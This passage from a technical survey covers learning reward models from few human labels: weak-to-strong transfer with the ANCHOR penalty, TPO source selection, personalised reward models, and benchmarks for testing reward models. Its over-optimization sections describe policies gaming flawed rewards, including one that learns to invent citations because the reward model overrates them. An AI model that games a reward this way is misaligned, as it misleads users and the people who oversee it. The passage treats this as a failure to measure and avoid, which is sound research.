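Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, asked whether a student's improvement carries over to other preference datasets. They used three datasets about helpfulness (the helpful part of HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (the harmless part of HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, they trained a teacher with 1 to 2 billion parameters on half of the training pairs and had it relabel the other half for a student with 8 billion. They then tested the student on its own dataset and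 on the other two in the same category, which neither model had seen. They did this with both Llama and Qwen models.

Let A(S, T) be the accuracy on dataset T of a model trained on dataset S. Three measures compare the student with its teacher:

- source gain = A_student(S, S) − A_teacher(S, S)
- transfer gain = A_student(S, T) − A_teacher(S, T)
- net transfer score = transfer gain − max(0, −source gain)

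The net transfer score takes a student's gain on a new dataset and subtracts any loss on the dataset it was trained on. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons and the weak one picks the label. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 9.95 points on HH-RLHF but fell 15.67 points behind it on HelpSteer3, for a net transfer score of −5.72.

Several students did better on the dataset they were trained on but worse on others. A Qwen student trained with SEAM on PKU-SafeRLHF gained 3.4 points on that dataset but scored 8.5 points below its teacher on the harmless part of HH-RLHF and 2.7 points below it on RAIL. Le and colleagues trained a Llama student to make more confident predictions, and it gained 3.3 points on HH-RLHF's harmless pairs but lost 0.3 on RAIL.

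Plain weak-to-strong training did better than the paper's title suggests. On average across the published results, students trained this way beat their teachers by 1.2 points on the dataset they were trained on and by 2.4 points on the others. Only one of the 24 gains on other datasets was negative (−0.04). Both students and teachers had low accuracy on those datasets. On HH-RLHF's helpful pairs, for example, the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 was right 54.4% of the time and its teacher 53.0%.

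Le and colleagues also compared the students with 8-billion-parameter models trained on the test dataset's own labels. Plain students were 1.0 point behind on their source dataset and 6.4 points behind on the others. The 6.4-point gap shrank to 5.2 when students learned from the source dataset's original labels instead of the teacher's. Most of the gap therefore comes from differences between the datasets, which better source labels wouldn't remove. The datasets differ in many ways, including the instructions given to raters and the average length of chosen responses, which is 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in HH-RLHF's helpful pairs.

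#### ANCHOR: a penalty on drift

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on one dataset replaces general features with features specific to that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student and penalises the distance between the two models' hidden states. For a response of T tokens and hidden states h with d entries each, the penalty is

D = (1 / dT) Σ_t ‖ h_t(student) − h_t(frozen copy) ‖².

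The full loss for a pair is the weak-to-strong loss plus λ times the sum of D over both responses. The hidden states come from the last layer. Le and colleagues set λ to 0.0001, and values of 0.001 and 0.01 gave worse results in most tests. They didn't test values between 0 and 0.0001, so a smaller λ might work better.

The next table compares ANCHOR with simpler ways of limiting fine-tuning, for the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3. The figures are percentage-point gains over the teacher.

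| Method | HelpSteer3 | HH-RLHF, helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weak-to-strong | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| 75% of the fine-tuning update | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Smaller low-rank update | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Penalty on changes in weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every form of restraint improved transfer here, and early stopping requires nothing extra. Scaling back the update is equivalent to merging with the pretrained model, and it soon became harmful as the update shrank. At 50% of the update, the student fell 17 points below its teacher on HelpSteer3. With Qwen, even 75% was harmful.

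Across all datasets and both model families, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons: 10 of 12 source gains, 13 of 24 transfer gains and 18 of 24 net transfer scores. This total slightly overstates its advantage because it counts both transfer gains and net transfer scores. The two are identical for ANCHOR because it never fell below its teacher on the source dataset. Its average transfer gain was about one point higher than that of plain training.

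One of those winning net scores is negative. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 gained 0.33 points on its own dataset but did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on HH-RLHF's helpful pairs, and neither stronger penalties nor a different layer fixed this. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also did worse than the small teacher on those pairs. The two datasets seem to reflect different preferences, and preserving pretrained features can't resolve that difference. On RAIL, the Qwen student only matched its teacher.

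When used as reward models to choose among four UltraFeedback responses, Llama students trained with ANCHOR also picked the best one 2.2 percentage points more often, on average, than those given plain training. ANCHOR added about 14% to the training time.

These results don't show that weak-to-strong training reduces the number of labels needed. The teachers learned from between 3,900 and 57,700 labelled pairs, and a developer who still has those pairs can train the larger model on them directly. The method is useful mainly when a developer still has the old reward model but not its training data. ANCHOR may be more widely useful, because its penalty doesn't depend on where the labels come from. It could also protect a large model fine-tuned on a few hundred human labels, although Le and colleagues didn't test this.

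### Letting a flawed reward model choose what people compare

A weak teacher's labels pass its mistakes on to the student. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by leaving all the labelling to people and using imperfect reward models only to influence which responses they see. If a source reward model overrates length, people compare more long answers than they otherwise would, but they can still mark a long answer as worse.

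#### Policy coverage

Comparisons are most useful when they include responses like those the best possible policy would write. Huang and colleagues measure this with policy coverage. For the best policy π* and the policy π that produces the responses, it is

C = average of π*(y|x) / π(y|x), over responses y sampled from π*.

The lowest possible value of C is 1, which means the two policies are identical, and high values mean poor coverage. Suppose a prompt has only two answers and the best policy writes the good one 80% of the time. If the current policy writes it 40% of the time, C is 0.8 × (0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × (0.2/0.6) ≈ 1.7. If the current policy writes it only 1% of the time, C is about 64, and people will rarely see the good answer.

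A policy trained on a flawed reward may cover the best policy well even though the reward is wrong in places. Let J be the true objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty, and let R be the largest possible reward. Huang and colleagues prove that

C ≤ 1 + κ · ( J(π*) − J(π) ) / β,

where κ grows roughly like e^(2R/β). A policy that scores nearly as well as the best one on the true objective must therefore also write the best policy's responses reasonably often.

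The KL penalty makes this possible. Suppose one answer is worth 1 and another 0.99. Without the penalty, a policy that always writes the second answer loses only 0.01, yet it never produces the first, so C is infinite. With the penalty, the best policy spreads its probability over both answers, so a policy that never writes one of them is no longer close to the best.

The bound is far too loose to calculate with, since κ is about 485 million when R is 1 and β is 0.1. The bound supports choosing the source policy with the highest true objective, but it doesn't predict how many comparisons that choice will save.

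#### Choosing a source, and when to stop using it

The developer doesn't know in advance which source reward model is best. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, TPO, learns this from the comparisons as they come in. A fixed share α of the comparisons uses an ordinary method for learning from new feedback. For the rest, TPO chooses among one policy per source reward model and one policy fitted to all the human comparisons collected so far:

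1. Fit a reward model to the comparisons and use it to estimate each source policy's objective.
2. Add a bonus to each estimate that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of times TPO has used that source. This makes it try sources it knows little about.
3. For the policy fitted to human comparisons, use a cautious lower estimate instead.
4. Collect the next comparison with whichever policy has the highest figure.

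The source policies never improve because their rewards are fixed. The fitted policy improves with every comparison and eventually outperforms them, and TPO then stops relying on the sources.

The theory describes regret, the total amount by which the policies used to collect data fell short of J(π*). With W sources, the best of which falls short by Δ, the transfer part of the regret after t comparisons grows at most like W√t while t is below W²/Δ². With four sources and Δ = 0.1, this bound covers the first 1,600 comparisons, ignoring constants. Standard learning from new feedback has a regret bound of √(Ct), where C measures the policy class's complexity and is normally much larger than W². After enough further comparisons, TPO's regret grows like √t without any such factor.

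The early benefit depends on having at least one good source. If all are poor, Δ is large and the early stage ends quickly. Testing bad sources still uses up comparisons. In the worst case, the analysis allows regret 1/α times as large as without transfer (five times for α = 0.2), although this excess disappears as data accumulate.

#### Win rates instead of estimated values

The full algorithm requires too much computation for language models. A simpler version picks the source whose responses most often beat the current policy's, with a similar bonus for sources it has rarely tried. If no source wins often enough, the policy learns only from its own responses, as in ordinary repeated DPO. Win rate is a weaker guide than the one used in the theory, because Huang and colleagues prove that a low win rate against a good policy implies poor coverage, but a high win rate doesn't guarantee good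 coverage.

They tested this version on news summaries with T5-small, which has only 80 million parameters, and used a gold reward model in place of people. The four sources were two automatic measures of similarity to a human-written summary and the probabilities that two larger T5 models assigned to a response. For each prompt, they used the chosen source to pick four of 32 responses from the current policy, then added four more from the policy without selection. The gold reward model scored all eight, and the best and worst became a pair for DPO.

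After three rounds with DPO, the resulting policy beat one trained without transfer in 54.0% of comparisons. Replacing DPO with two related training methods, IPO and XPO, gave win rates of 55.3% and 52.2%. The DPO version won 53.3% of comparisons against a policy that always used the worst source and 50.6%, essentially a tie, against one that always used the best. The algorithm therefore found the best source without having it specified in advance. By the third round, it had mostly gone back to learning without transfer, as the theory predicts.

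Selecting from the policy's own responses also worked better than using summaries written by the larger T5 models. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on those summaries was harder because the small model would rarely write such summaries itself.

The gains in Huang and colleagues' experiment are small, and it used far more feedback than a developer with few labels could collect. Each round had 10,000 prompts with eight scored responses each. People would need about ten comparisons per prompt to find the best and worst of the eight, or 100,000 per round. The theory predicts the largest benefit in the first few hundred or thousand comparisons, a range the experiment doesn't cover.

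## Adapting to a new task or person from a few comparisons

TPO can only choose among finished reward models. Sometimes a developer instead has comparisons from many earlier users or tasks, such as a thousand users' choices or a robot's ten previous tasks, but perhaps only five to fifty from a new one. The earlier comparisons show how preferences vary, including which qualities people weigh differently and which they agree on. A few comparisons may then be enough to estimate how the new user's or task's preferences fit that pattern.

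### Starting weights that adapt quickly

Preference pretraining looks for weights that already do well on the earlier data. Meta-learning looks for weights that do well after a little training on a new case. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, applied a standard meta-learning algorithm, MAML, to reward models for robots. Let ψ be the starting weights, Dᵢ the comparisons for earlier task i, and L the Bradley-Terry loss. The inner update adapts the weights to one task:

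ψᵢ′ = ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ).

The outer update changes the starting weights so that the adapted ones do better:

ψ ← ψ − β ∇_ψ Σᵢ L(ψᵢ′, Dᵢ).

Here α and β are learning rates. For a new task, the developer runs only the inner update, usually for several steps. Each time new comparisons arrive, Hejna and Sadigh restart from ψ and adapt on all the comparisons so far. This worked better than continuing to adapt the latest weights.

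In one meta-learning experiment, a reward model was pretrained on ten simulated robot tasks, such as opening windows, and tested on six new ones. With a twentieth of the comparisons that PEBBLE had originally used, the robot solved almost all of the new tasks nearly every time. PEBBLE needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, however, so a twentieth is still 1,250. That count also excludes the comparisons for the earlier tasks, which people didn't have to label because a program did so from known rewards. None of the main baselines was an ordinary reward model pretrained on the same ten tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction came from meta-learning itself.

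Some tests also used feedback from people, who could skip difficult pairs because the pairs with the most disagreement among the reward models often looked identical to them. Earlier tasks can mislead a pretrained reward model. In one of these tests, a robot could close a door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE made progress that way, but the pretrained reward model favoured grasping the handle first.

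*One Adapts to Any* (2026) personalises reward models for text by starting from meta-learned weights. Training emphasises people whose preferences are hard to learn.

### Shared components with personal weights

MAML adapts a whole network, which has far more weights than twenty comparisons can determine. A low-rank reward model leaves only a few numbers to fit. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write person i's reward as

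rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · R(x, y),

where R gives each response B scores, one per component, and wᵢ contains the person's weights. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. Training on the earlier people fits R and all their weights together. For a new person, the developer keeps R fixed and fits only w.

Suppose R has two components, which score detail and warmth. A new person gives detail a weight of w and warmth a weight of 1 − w, and makes three comparisons:

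| Comparison | Chosen minus rejected, detail | Chosen minus rejected, warmth | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −2 | 4w − 2 |
| 2 | +2 | −1 | 3w − 1 |
| 3 | −1 | +3 | 3 − 4w |

The first two choices favour a high w and the third a low one. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at w = 0.72, so the person seems to care more about detail.

By the Fisher information formula, the standard error of that estimate is 0.33, so almost any weight is still possible. If w averages 0.5 among earlier people, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best estimate for this person is 0.56. The three answers reduce the typical error from 0.20 to 0.17. Reducing it to 0.10 would take about 25 comparisons like these in total.

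#### How much the personal weights add

Bose and colleagues trained the components on embeddings from an existing reward model and tested them on three datasets. PersonalLLM has simulated users, each a weighted mixture of ten reward models. The other two datasets have real people, who are TL;DR's annotators and the participants in PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from 75 countries. The table gives percentage accuracy for people whose comparisons were not used to train the components. It includes *PAL* (2024), which describes each person as a mixture of typical people.

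| Dataset | Comparisons per new person | One reward model for everyone | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 9 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per earlier person | 50 | 60.0 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per earlier person | 50 | 64.3 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

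PersonalLLM's users fit LoRe's assumption exactly, since their rewards are weighted sums of shared components. TL;DR is a harder test, but the comparison there isn't quite fair because LoRe used more data. In the third row, the single reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons by 20 earlier people, while LoRe used those plus 1,000 more by the 20 new people to fit their weights. A single reward model trained on 3,000 comparisons, all by earlier people, reached 64.3%. If the new people's comparisons are about as useful for training a single model as the earlier people's, LoRe's lead of 6.2 points in that row shrinks to about 2.

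The ten-point lead on PRISM is surprising because three comparisons gave so little information in the worked example. LoRe's components may simply make a better general reward model than the baseline. Giving every new person the average weights of the earlier people would test this.

Each of the earlier people must also have supplied enough comparisons. In simulations, *PAL* found that learning separate preferences can lower accuracy when each person has supplied too few.

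#### Components without names

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same structure but allows negative weights. It adds a penalty on ‖w‖² to stop a few answers from producing extreme weights. This pulls a new person's weights towards zero, where all responses get the same score. A penalty on the distance from the average weights would instead treat the new person as typical until their answers suggested otherwise.

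The learned components aren't unique. If you mix them with any invertible matrix and apply the inverse to the weights, every reward stays the same. A component therefore need not correspond to a recognisable trait such as warmth.

In the human test, 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons, which the method selected to reduce uncertainty about each volunteer's weights. The volunteers then preferred the method's personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The default answers weren't tuned to what these volunteers liked on average, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of personal weights.

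When experts know what matters, they can name the components by hand. In *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024) worked with experts from an online shop to choose seven qualities for judging summaries of product reviews, including coverage of the product's features, faithfulness to reviewers' opinions and conciseness. A language model scored each summary on all seven, and a small network learned from 940 human comparisons how to combine the scores. Their claim of using 21 times less data compares the size of their dataset with that of the smallest public one, which covers a different task. They didn't train an ordinary reward model on the same 940 pairs.

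### Reading the comparisons as input

Fitting weights isn't the only way to use a new person's answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) trains a network to read the comparisons and output the component weights in one pass. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, drop the components and put the comparisons in a language model's prompt. Training has four steps:

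1. Choose an earlier user and put several of that user's comparisons, with their labels, in the prompt.
2. Add a new question that the same user has also judged.
3. Train the model to favour the response that this user preferred.
4. Repeat with other users and other selections of comparisons.

This is also meta-learning, but for a new person the model adapts by reading and its weights stay fixed. The third step uses either DPO or IPO, a related method with the loss

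( h − 1/(2β) )²,

where h is the chosen response's log[π/π_ref] minus the rejected one's. IPO aims for a fixed value of h, whereas DPO always rewards a larger one. In an optional extra step, the model first writes a description of the user and then answers with that description in view.

#### Building synthetic users

No public dataset had enough comparisons from enough people, so Singh and colleagues used language models to generate over a million comparisons. For general questions, they created 1,500 simulated users from combinations of age, gender and location. Language models wrote answers from different viewpoints, such as learning to cook from videos or from a recipe book, and a judge model chose between them for each user.

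A short description of a user often doesn't determine which response they would prefer. Someone described only as a 46-year-old journalist might prefer vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. In such cases, the method picks a response at random and adds a matching detail to the description, so that later choices agree with it. This reduced the average entropy of the labels from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly equivalent to a user going from making the same choice 66% of the time to 97%.

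Real people are less predictable than synthetic users. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices 68% of the time, the rate expected if each choice independently favoured the same response 80% of the time. One answer from a user who is 97% reliable shifts the log-odds by 3.5, but an answer from one who is 80% reliable shifts them by only 1.4. A model trained on synthetic users may therefore give too much weight to a single answer from a real person. Randomly reversing some labels in the training prompts might reduce this error.

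#### Win rates with synthetic and real people

Singh and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and compared its answers with the original model's. For each synthetic user, GPT-4o read the user's full description and chose the better answer.

| Method | Win rate over the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Comparisons in the prompt, no training | 63.2 |
| IPO without personal comparisons | 72.4 |
| FSPO, 1 comparison | 65.7 |
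| FSPO, 4 comparisons | 72.1 |
| FSPO, 8 comparisons | 82.6 |
| FSPO, 8 comparisons and a written description | 90.3 |
| Untrained model given the true description | 90.9 |

Most of FSPO's advantage over the untrained model comes from learning what users like in general. With eight comparisons, FSPO's win rate against the untrained model was 33 points above an even split, while that of IPO, which uses no information about the individual, was 22 points above. With four comparisons, FSPO did no better than IPO.

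For the human test, 50 people labelled nine pairs and then compared answers to 11 further questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the untrained model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on example answers 72.3% of the time. The test did not compare FSPO with an unpersonalised model trained on preferences. Since IPO alone won 72.4% of comparisons with synthetic users, general preference training could explain the whole 68.2%.

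On PRISM, FSPO predicted real people's choices with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for IPO. This is the best evidence that FSPO learns something about individuals, although the test covered choices between existing responses, not the quality of new ones.

### When binary labels are not enough

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simple model of this kind can fail for unfamiliar people however many comparisons it reads. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ. Let δ be the difference in features between two responses, and let z be 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 otherwise. Their model, a transformer with one layer of linear attention, predicts the choice for a new pair δ_new as

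σ( (average of z·δ over the prompt) · U δ_new ),

where training fixes the matrix U. With unlimited comparisons, the average approaches the mean of tanh(δ·θ/2)·δ. The tanh compresses strong preferences more than weak ones, and no fixed matrix can undo that for every possible θ.

Suppose the two responses in each comparison in the prompt differ by 1 on one of two qualities and are equal on the other, and every earlier person gave each quality a weight of 1 or −1. The average label for a quality is then 0.46 or −0.46, and U learns to multiply it by 2.16. For a new person with weights of 3 and 1, the averages are 0.91 and 0.46, which the model converts to weights of 1.96 and 1. If response A is 1 unit better on the first quality and response B is 2.5 units better on the second, the person prefers A (3 against 2.5), but the model predicts B (1.96 against 2.5).

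The paper says that even expressive transformers cannot adapt from binary labels, which is a stronger claim than its theorem supports. The failure comes from the fixed linear readout. Ordinary logistic regression, which LoRe's fit resembles, recovers θ from enough binary labels if the pairs vary in every feature. A deeper transformer could in principle learn to do the same.

Sun, Xu and Wei's remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In a standard model of decision-making, evidence drifts towards one option at a speed equal to the reward margin, plus random noise, until it crosses a threshold. Strong preferences then produce faster choices, and

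average z / average response time = 2 × margin.

The ratio is linear in θ, so a fixed matrix can decode it correctly. Besides the linear reward and the model of decision times, the proof assumes that several people with identical preferences answer every question, so that their labels and times can be averaged. Adapting to one new user doesn't meet this last assumption. Response times for long texts would also depend heavily on reading speed, which the model leaves out.

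On simulated data, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy for unfamiliar people from 69.4% to 87.5%, but lowered it for familiar people from 92.5% to 90.5%. On real choices between foods, with 16 comparisons in the prompt, response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar people from 63.1% to 70.5%. Choosing between foods takes no reading, so the benefit for text is still uncertain.

### People unlike the earlier ones

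All three mechanisms work best for people who resemble those seen in training. In the example with detail and warmth, someone who dislikes detail needs a negative weight on it, which LoRe doesn't allow. The closest fit sets that weight to zero, no matter how many comparisons the person provides. Allowing negative weights solves this problem, but doesn't help someone who cares about a quality no component measures, such as whether an answer cites its sources. Components learned from a population mostly capture its common disagreements, so they are most likely to miss rare preferences.

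Synthetic populations can be even narrower. Singh and colleagues regenerated data when users disagreed too much, because meta-learning needs some overlap between users. Hejna and Sadigh expect that for a task far outside the range of earlier tasks, training a reward model from scratch would work better than adapting one.

### The person or the average person

A personalised model can beat a general-purpose one just by learning what most people in the dataset like. To rule this out, the personalised model should be compared with a single shared reward model, built from the same starting model and trained on all the same comparisons, including the new people's, without any record of who made them. Only the improvement over that shared model is evidence of personalisation. *One Adapts to Any* found that most personalised methods improved only slightly on a single shared reward model.

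A second check is to replace the new person's comparisons with somebody else's. If the personalised model's accuracy for the new person hardly drops, it wasn't making much use of their answers. The drop alone can overstate the benefit of using them, because another person's answers may be worse than none.

A developer with more comparisons per person should also train a separate reward model for each person as a baseline. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) includes this baseline and tests new users with 30, 100 and 300 pairs. It reports accuracy for each user as well as the average, since gains for the majority can raise the average even when accuracy falls for people with unusual preferences.

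## Testing whether the reward model has improved

Most of the results so far are based on either the reward model's accuracy on labelled pairs or the quality of the responses it helps to produce. These two measures can diverge. In iterated West-of-N, for example, the gains in accuracy on human-labelled pairs shrank with each round while the best-of-N selections kept improving. To judge whether augmentation or transfer has helped, a developer needs to know what each measure can miss.

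### Four measures, from cheap to expensive

- Accuracy on held-out human pairs costs only the labels kept out of training. It covers only responses like those in the test pairs, and it counts every wrong ranking equally.
- Benchmark accuracy needs no new labels, but the prompts and preferences may differ from those of the developer's own users.
- Best-of-N quality under an independent judge takes many samples per prompt. It reveals what happens when high scores decide which response wins, but the judge may have biases of its own.
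- Human ratings of the fine-tuned policy come closest to the real goal. They require a full training run, and a bad result may be the fault of the training settings instead of the reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so the same mistakes can affect both.

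### Over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues found that pushing the policy further towards a higher score first improved the summaries, as judged by human raters, and then made them worse through over-optimization.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the effect in 2022. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The gold score then followed

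gain = d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and gain = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, and the gain peaks at d = α/2β.

When α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25, with N at about 1,400. Doubling β to 0.4 halves the peak to 0.63 and moves it to N of about 12. By N = 1,400, the gain has then fallen to zero.

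More training comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization, although α and β had no simple relationship to the amount of data. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The earlier point about copied rows therefore also applies to a real model.

Aouad and colleagues later found a √(log M) trend for M comparisons. The trend also held with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking. The researchers tested it by selecting or reweighting existing samples, without training a policy.

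### How a reward model can pass the test and fail in use

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) starts with the mildest case, in which the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A reward model with 70% accuracy then has a correlation of 0.59 with true quality, and about 35% of any increase in its score reflects an increase in true quality. At 72% accuracy, the share is about 41%. Under these assumptions, stronger optimization wastes effort but never lowers true quality.

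Harm comes from a different kind of error, such as badly overrating a rare feature. Suppose one response in 200 contains an invented citation, and the reward model scores such responses above all others. A test set of 300 pairs has about three of these responses, so the mistake lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point. But best-of-16 sampling selects a response with an invented citation on 8% of prompts, and best-of-500 does so on 92%. Reinforcement learning can even train the policy to invent a citation every time.

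Such gaps are more likely when there are few labels. With 50 training pairs, there is a 61% chance that no response contains an invented citation, in which case the reward model can't learn from the labels to penalise invented citations. A test set of the same size would probably contain none either.

### RewardBench 2 and RMGAP

The original RewardBench has 2,985 prompts in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response. Many of the prompts came from existing benchmarks, and the best reward models now rank most of the pairs correctly.

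*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users, and Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests of language models. One of the six categories has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't strongly favour one right answer over another.

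Scores are about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. In the published table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads with 84.1%, ahead of much larger judge models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%). Those judges date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The leader scores 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. That second category has only 160 prompts, so its standard error is almost four points. The overall average has a standard error of about one point, so small differences in rank mean little.

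RewardBench 2 assumes that each prompt has answers everyone should accept. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can adjust when users want different things. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same question, written in different styles, and a prompt that calls for each style. In one item, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a terse, formal answer, while a request from someone running a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a longer, casual one. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which should leave the ranking of the responses unchanged.

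Qwen3-235B, a large language model prompted to rank all four responses at once, was the most accurate of 24 reward models, picking the right response out of four 49.27% of the time. But it gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt only 16% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was almost as accurate (49.16%) and far more consistent (58%). It also had the highest accuracy on pairs, 69.97%. The Llama version that leads RewardBench 2 is almost six points ahead of it on that benchmark but was two points behind it on pairs.

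Language models wrote both the responses and the tailored prompts in RMGAP, and people inspected only a random fifth of the items, so some apparent failures may come from prompts that don't clearly favour one response. Zhou and Li didn't measure how often people pick the intended response or test whether a higher RMGAP score leads to a better policy.

### How well the measures agree

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. They treated each in turn as the gold reward model and the others as learned ones, then measured how much of the possible gain a policy achieved when optimized against a learned model instead of the gold one. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select among 16 responses on seven standard tests.

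Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the most realistic test in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used each of nine reward models to choose the DPO training pairs for a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Visitors to Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and a few unmodified models.

The table shows how closely accuracy tracked each outcome. PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

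| Source | Accuracy measured on | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | RewardBench | Best-of-N, gold reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | RewardBench | PPO, gold reward model | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16, standard tests | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | Human votes | DPO, human votes | 0.77 |

Frick and colleagues tried many measures, and 0.77 was the highest correlation among them. With only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the human votes. Four of the nine policies ended up slightly below the model they started from, including the one trained with the largest reward model, though all four differences were within the margin of error. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes slightly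 better than its average accuracy did.

A reward model's accuracy predicts best-of-N performance better than it predicts performance in reinforcement learning. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for PPO, those scoring between about 50% and 68% on RewardBench 2 all produced similarly good policies. But results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different line of models from the policy or was trained on different kinds of prompts, and some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. They therefore recommend copying a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the finished model. In transfer learning, a borrowed reward model may do well on a benchmark and still suit the policy badly.

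Best-of-N can miss problems too. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model did about equally well in best-of-N, but two of them soon led to worse responses under PPO. In *R-Align* (2026), two judge models had similar benchmark scores, but a policy trained with one kept improving while a policy trained with the other collapsed, even as its reward rose. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores mainly by making responses longer, whereas lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

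The link is weaker still for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N and 0.37 with PPO for its own test, and between 0.03 and 0.14 for two other tests.

Researchers have tried to improve the accuracy test. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues for measuring accuracy on the training prompts, with responses from the current policy. This is sensible in principle, but Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using test responses from the policy's starting model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives more weight to wrong rankings that would mislead training. This usually predicted the final policy's performance better, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

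### What a gold reward model can't settle

Much of this evidence, and many of the augmentation experiments, rely on a gold reward model in place of people. It can cheaply label 300,000 pairs and score thousands of responses per prompt, so researchers can trace the whole curve from improvement to decline.

The shape of that curve depends on the choice of gold model. When Wen and colleagues used the reward model trained on clean labels as gold, the gold score hardly fell under strong optimization, but it fell for nearly every learned model when the gold model was trained with 15% of its labels flipped. All ten models had the same base model, so the difference came from the labels alone.

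A gold model that shares a learned model's bias towards length will also give a policy higher scores just for writing longer answers. Gold models are therefore useful for comparing methods under controlled conditions, but a claim that people will prefer the result requires human evaluation.

### A fair test of augmentation or transfer

Suppose a developer has 500 human labels and wants to know whether 10,000 judge-labelled pairs would help. The test needs four reward models, all built on the same base model and tuned with equal care:

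1. one trained on the 500 labels
2. one trained on the same 500 labels, repeated to match the number of training steps in the third
3. one trained on the 500 labels plus the 10,000 added pairs
4. one trained on the 500 labels plus as many extra human labels as the added pairs cost

The second shows whether longer training explains the gain. The fourth shows whether the method is worth its cost. At the prices in Skywork's sample budget, 10,000 guided judge labels cost $500, which would buy 1,000 human labels. Tripling the human data would add about 1.7 points of accuracy if the gain per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues measured on much larger datasets also held here. The method's cost should also include any human labels used to tune it or set its filters.

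The developer should repeat the comparison with several random sets of 500 labels, because a method can look good on one set by chance. The test pairs should come from the target language, domain or group of users. For transfer learning, a second test on the source shows what the reward model has lost there, and net transfer scores take this loss into account.

Splitting the data by prompt instead of by pair keeps responses to the same prompt from appearing in both the training and test sets. The developer should also search the added pairs for close paraphrases of test prompts. If the developer uses someone else's model and its training data are unknown, newly written prompts are the safest test.

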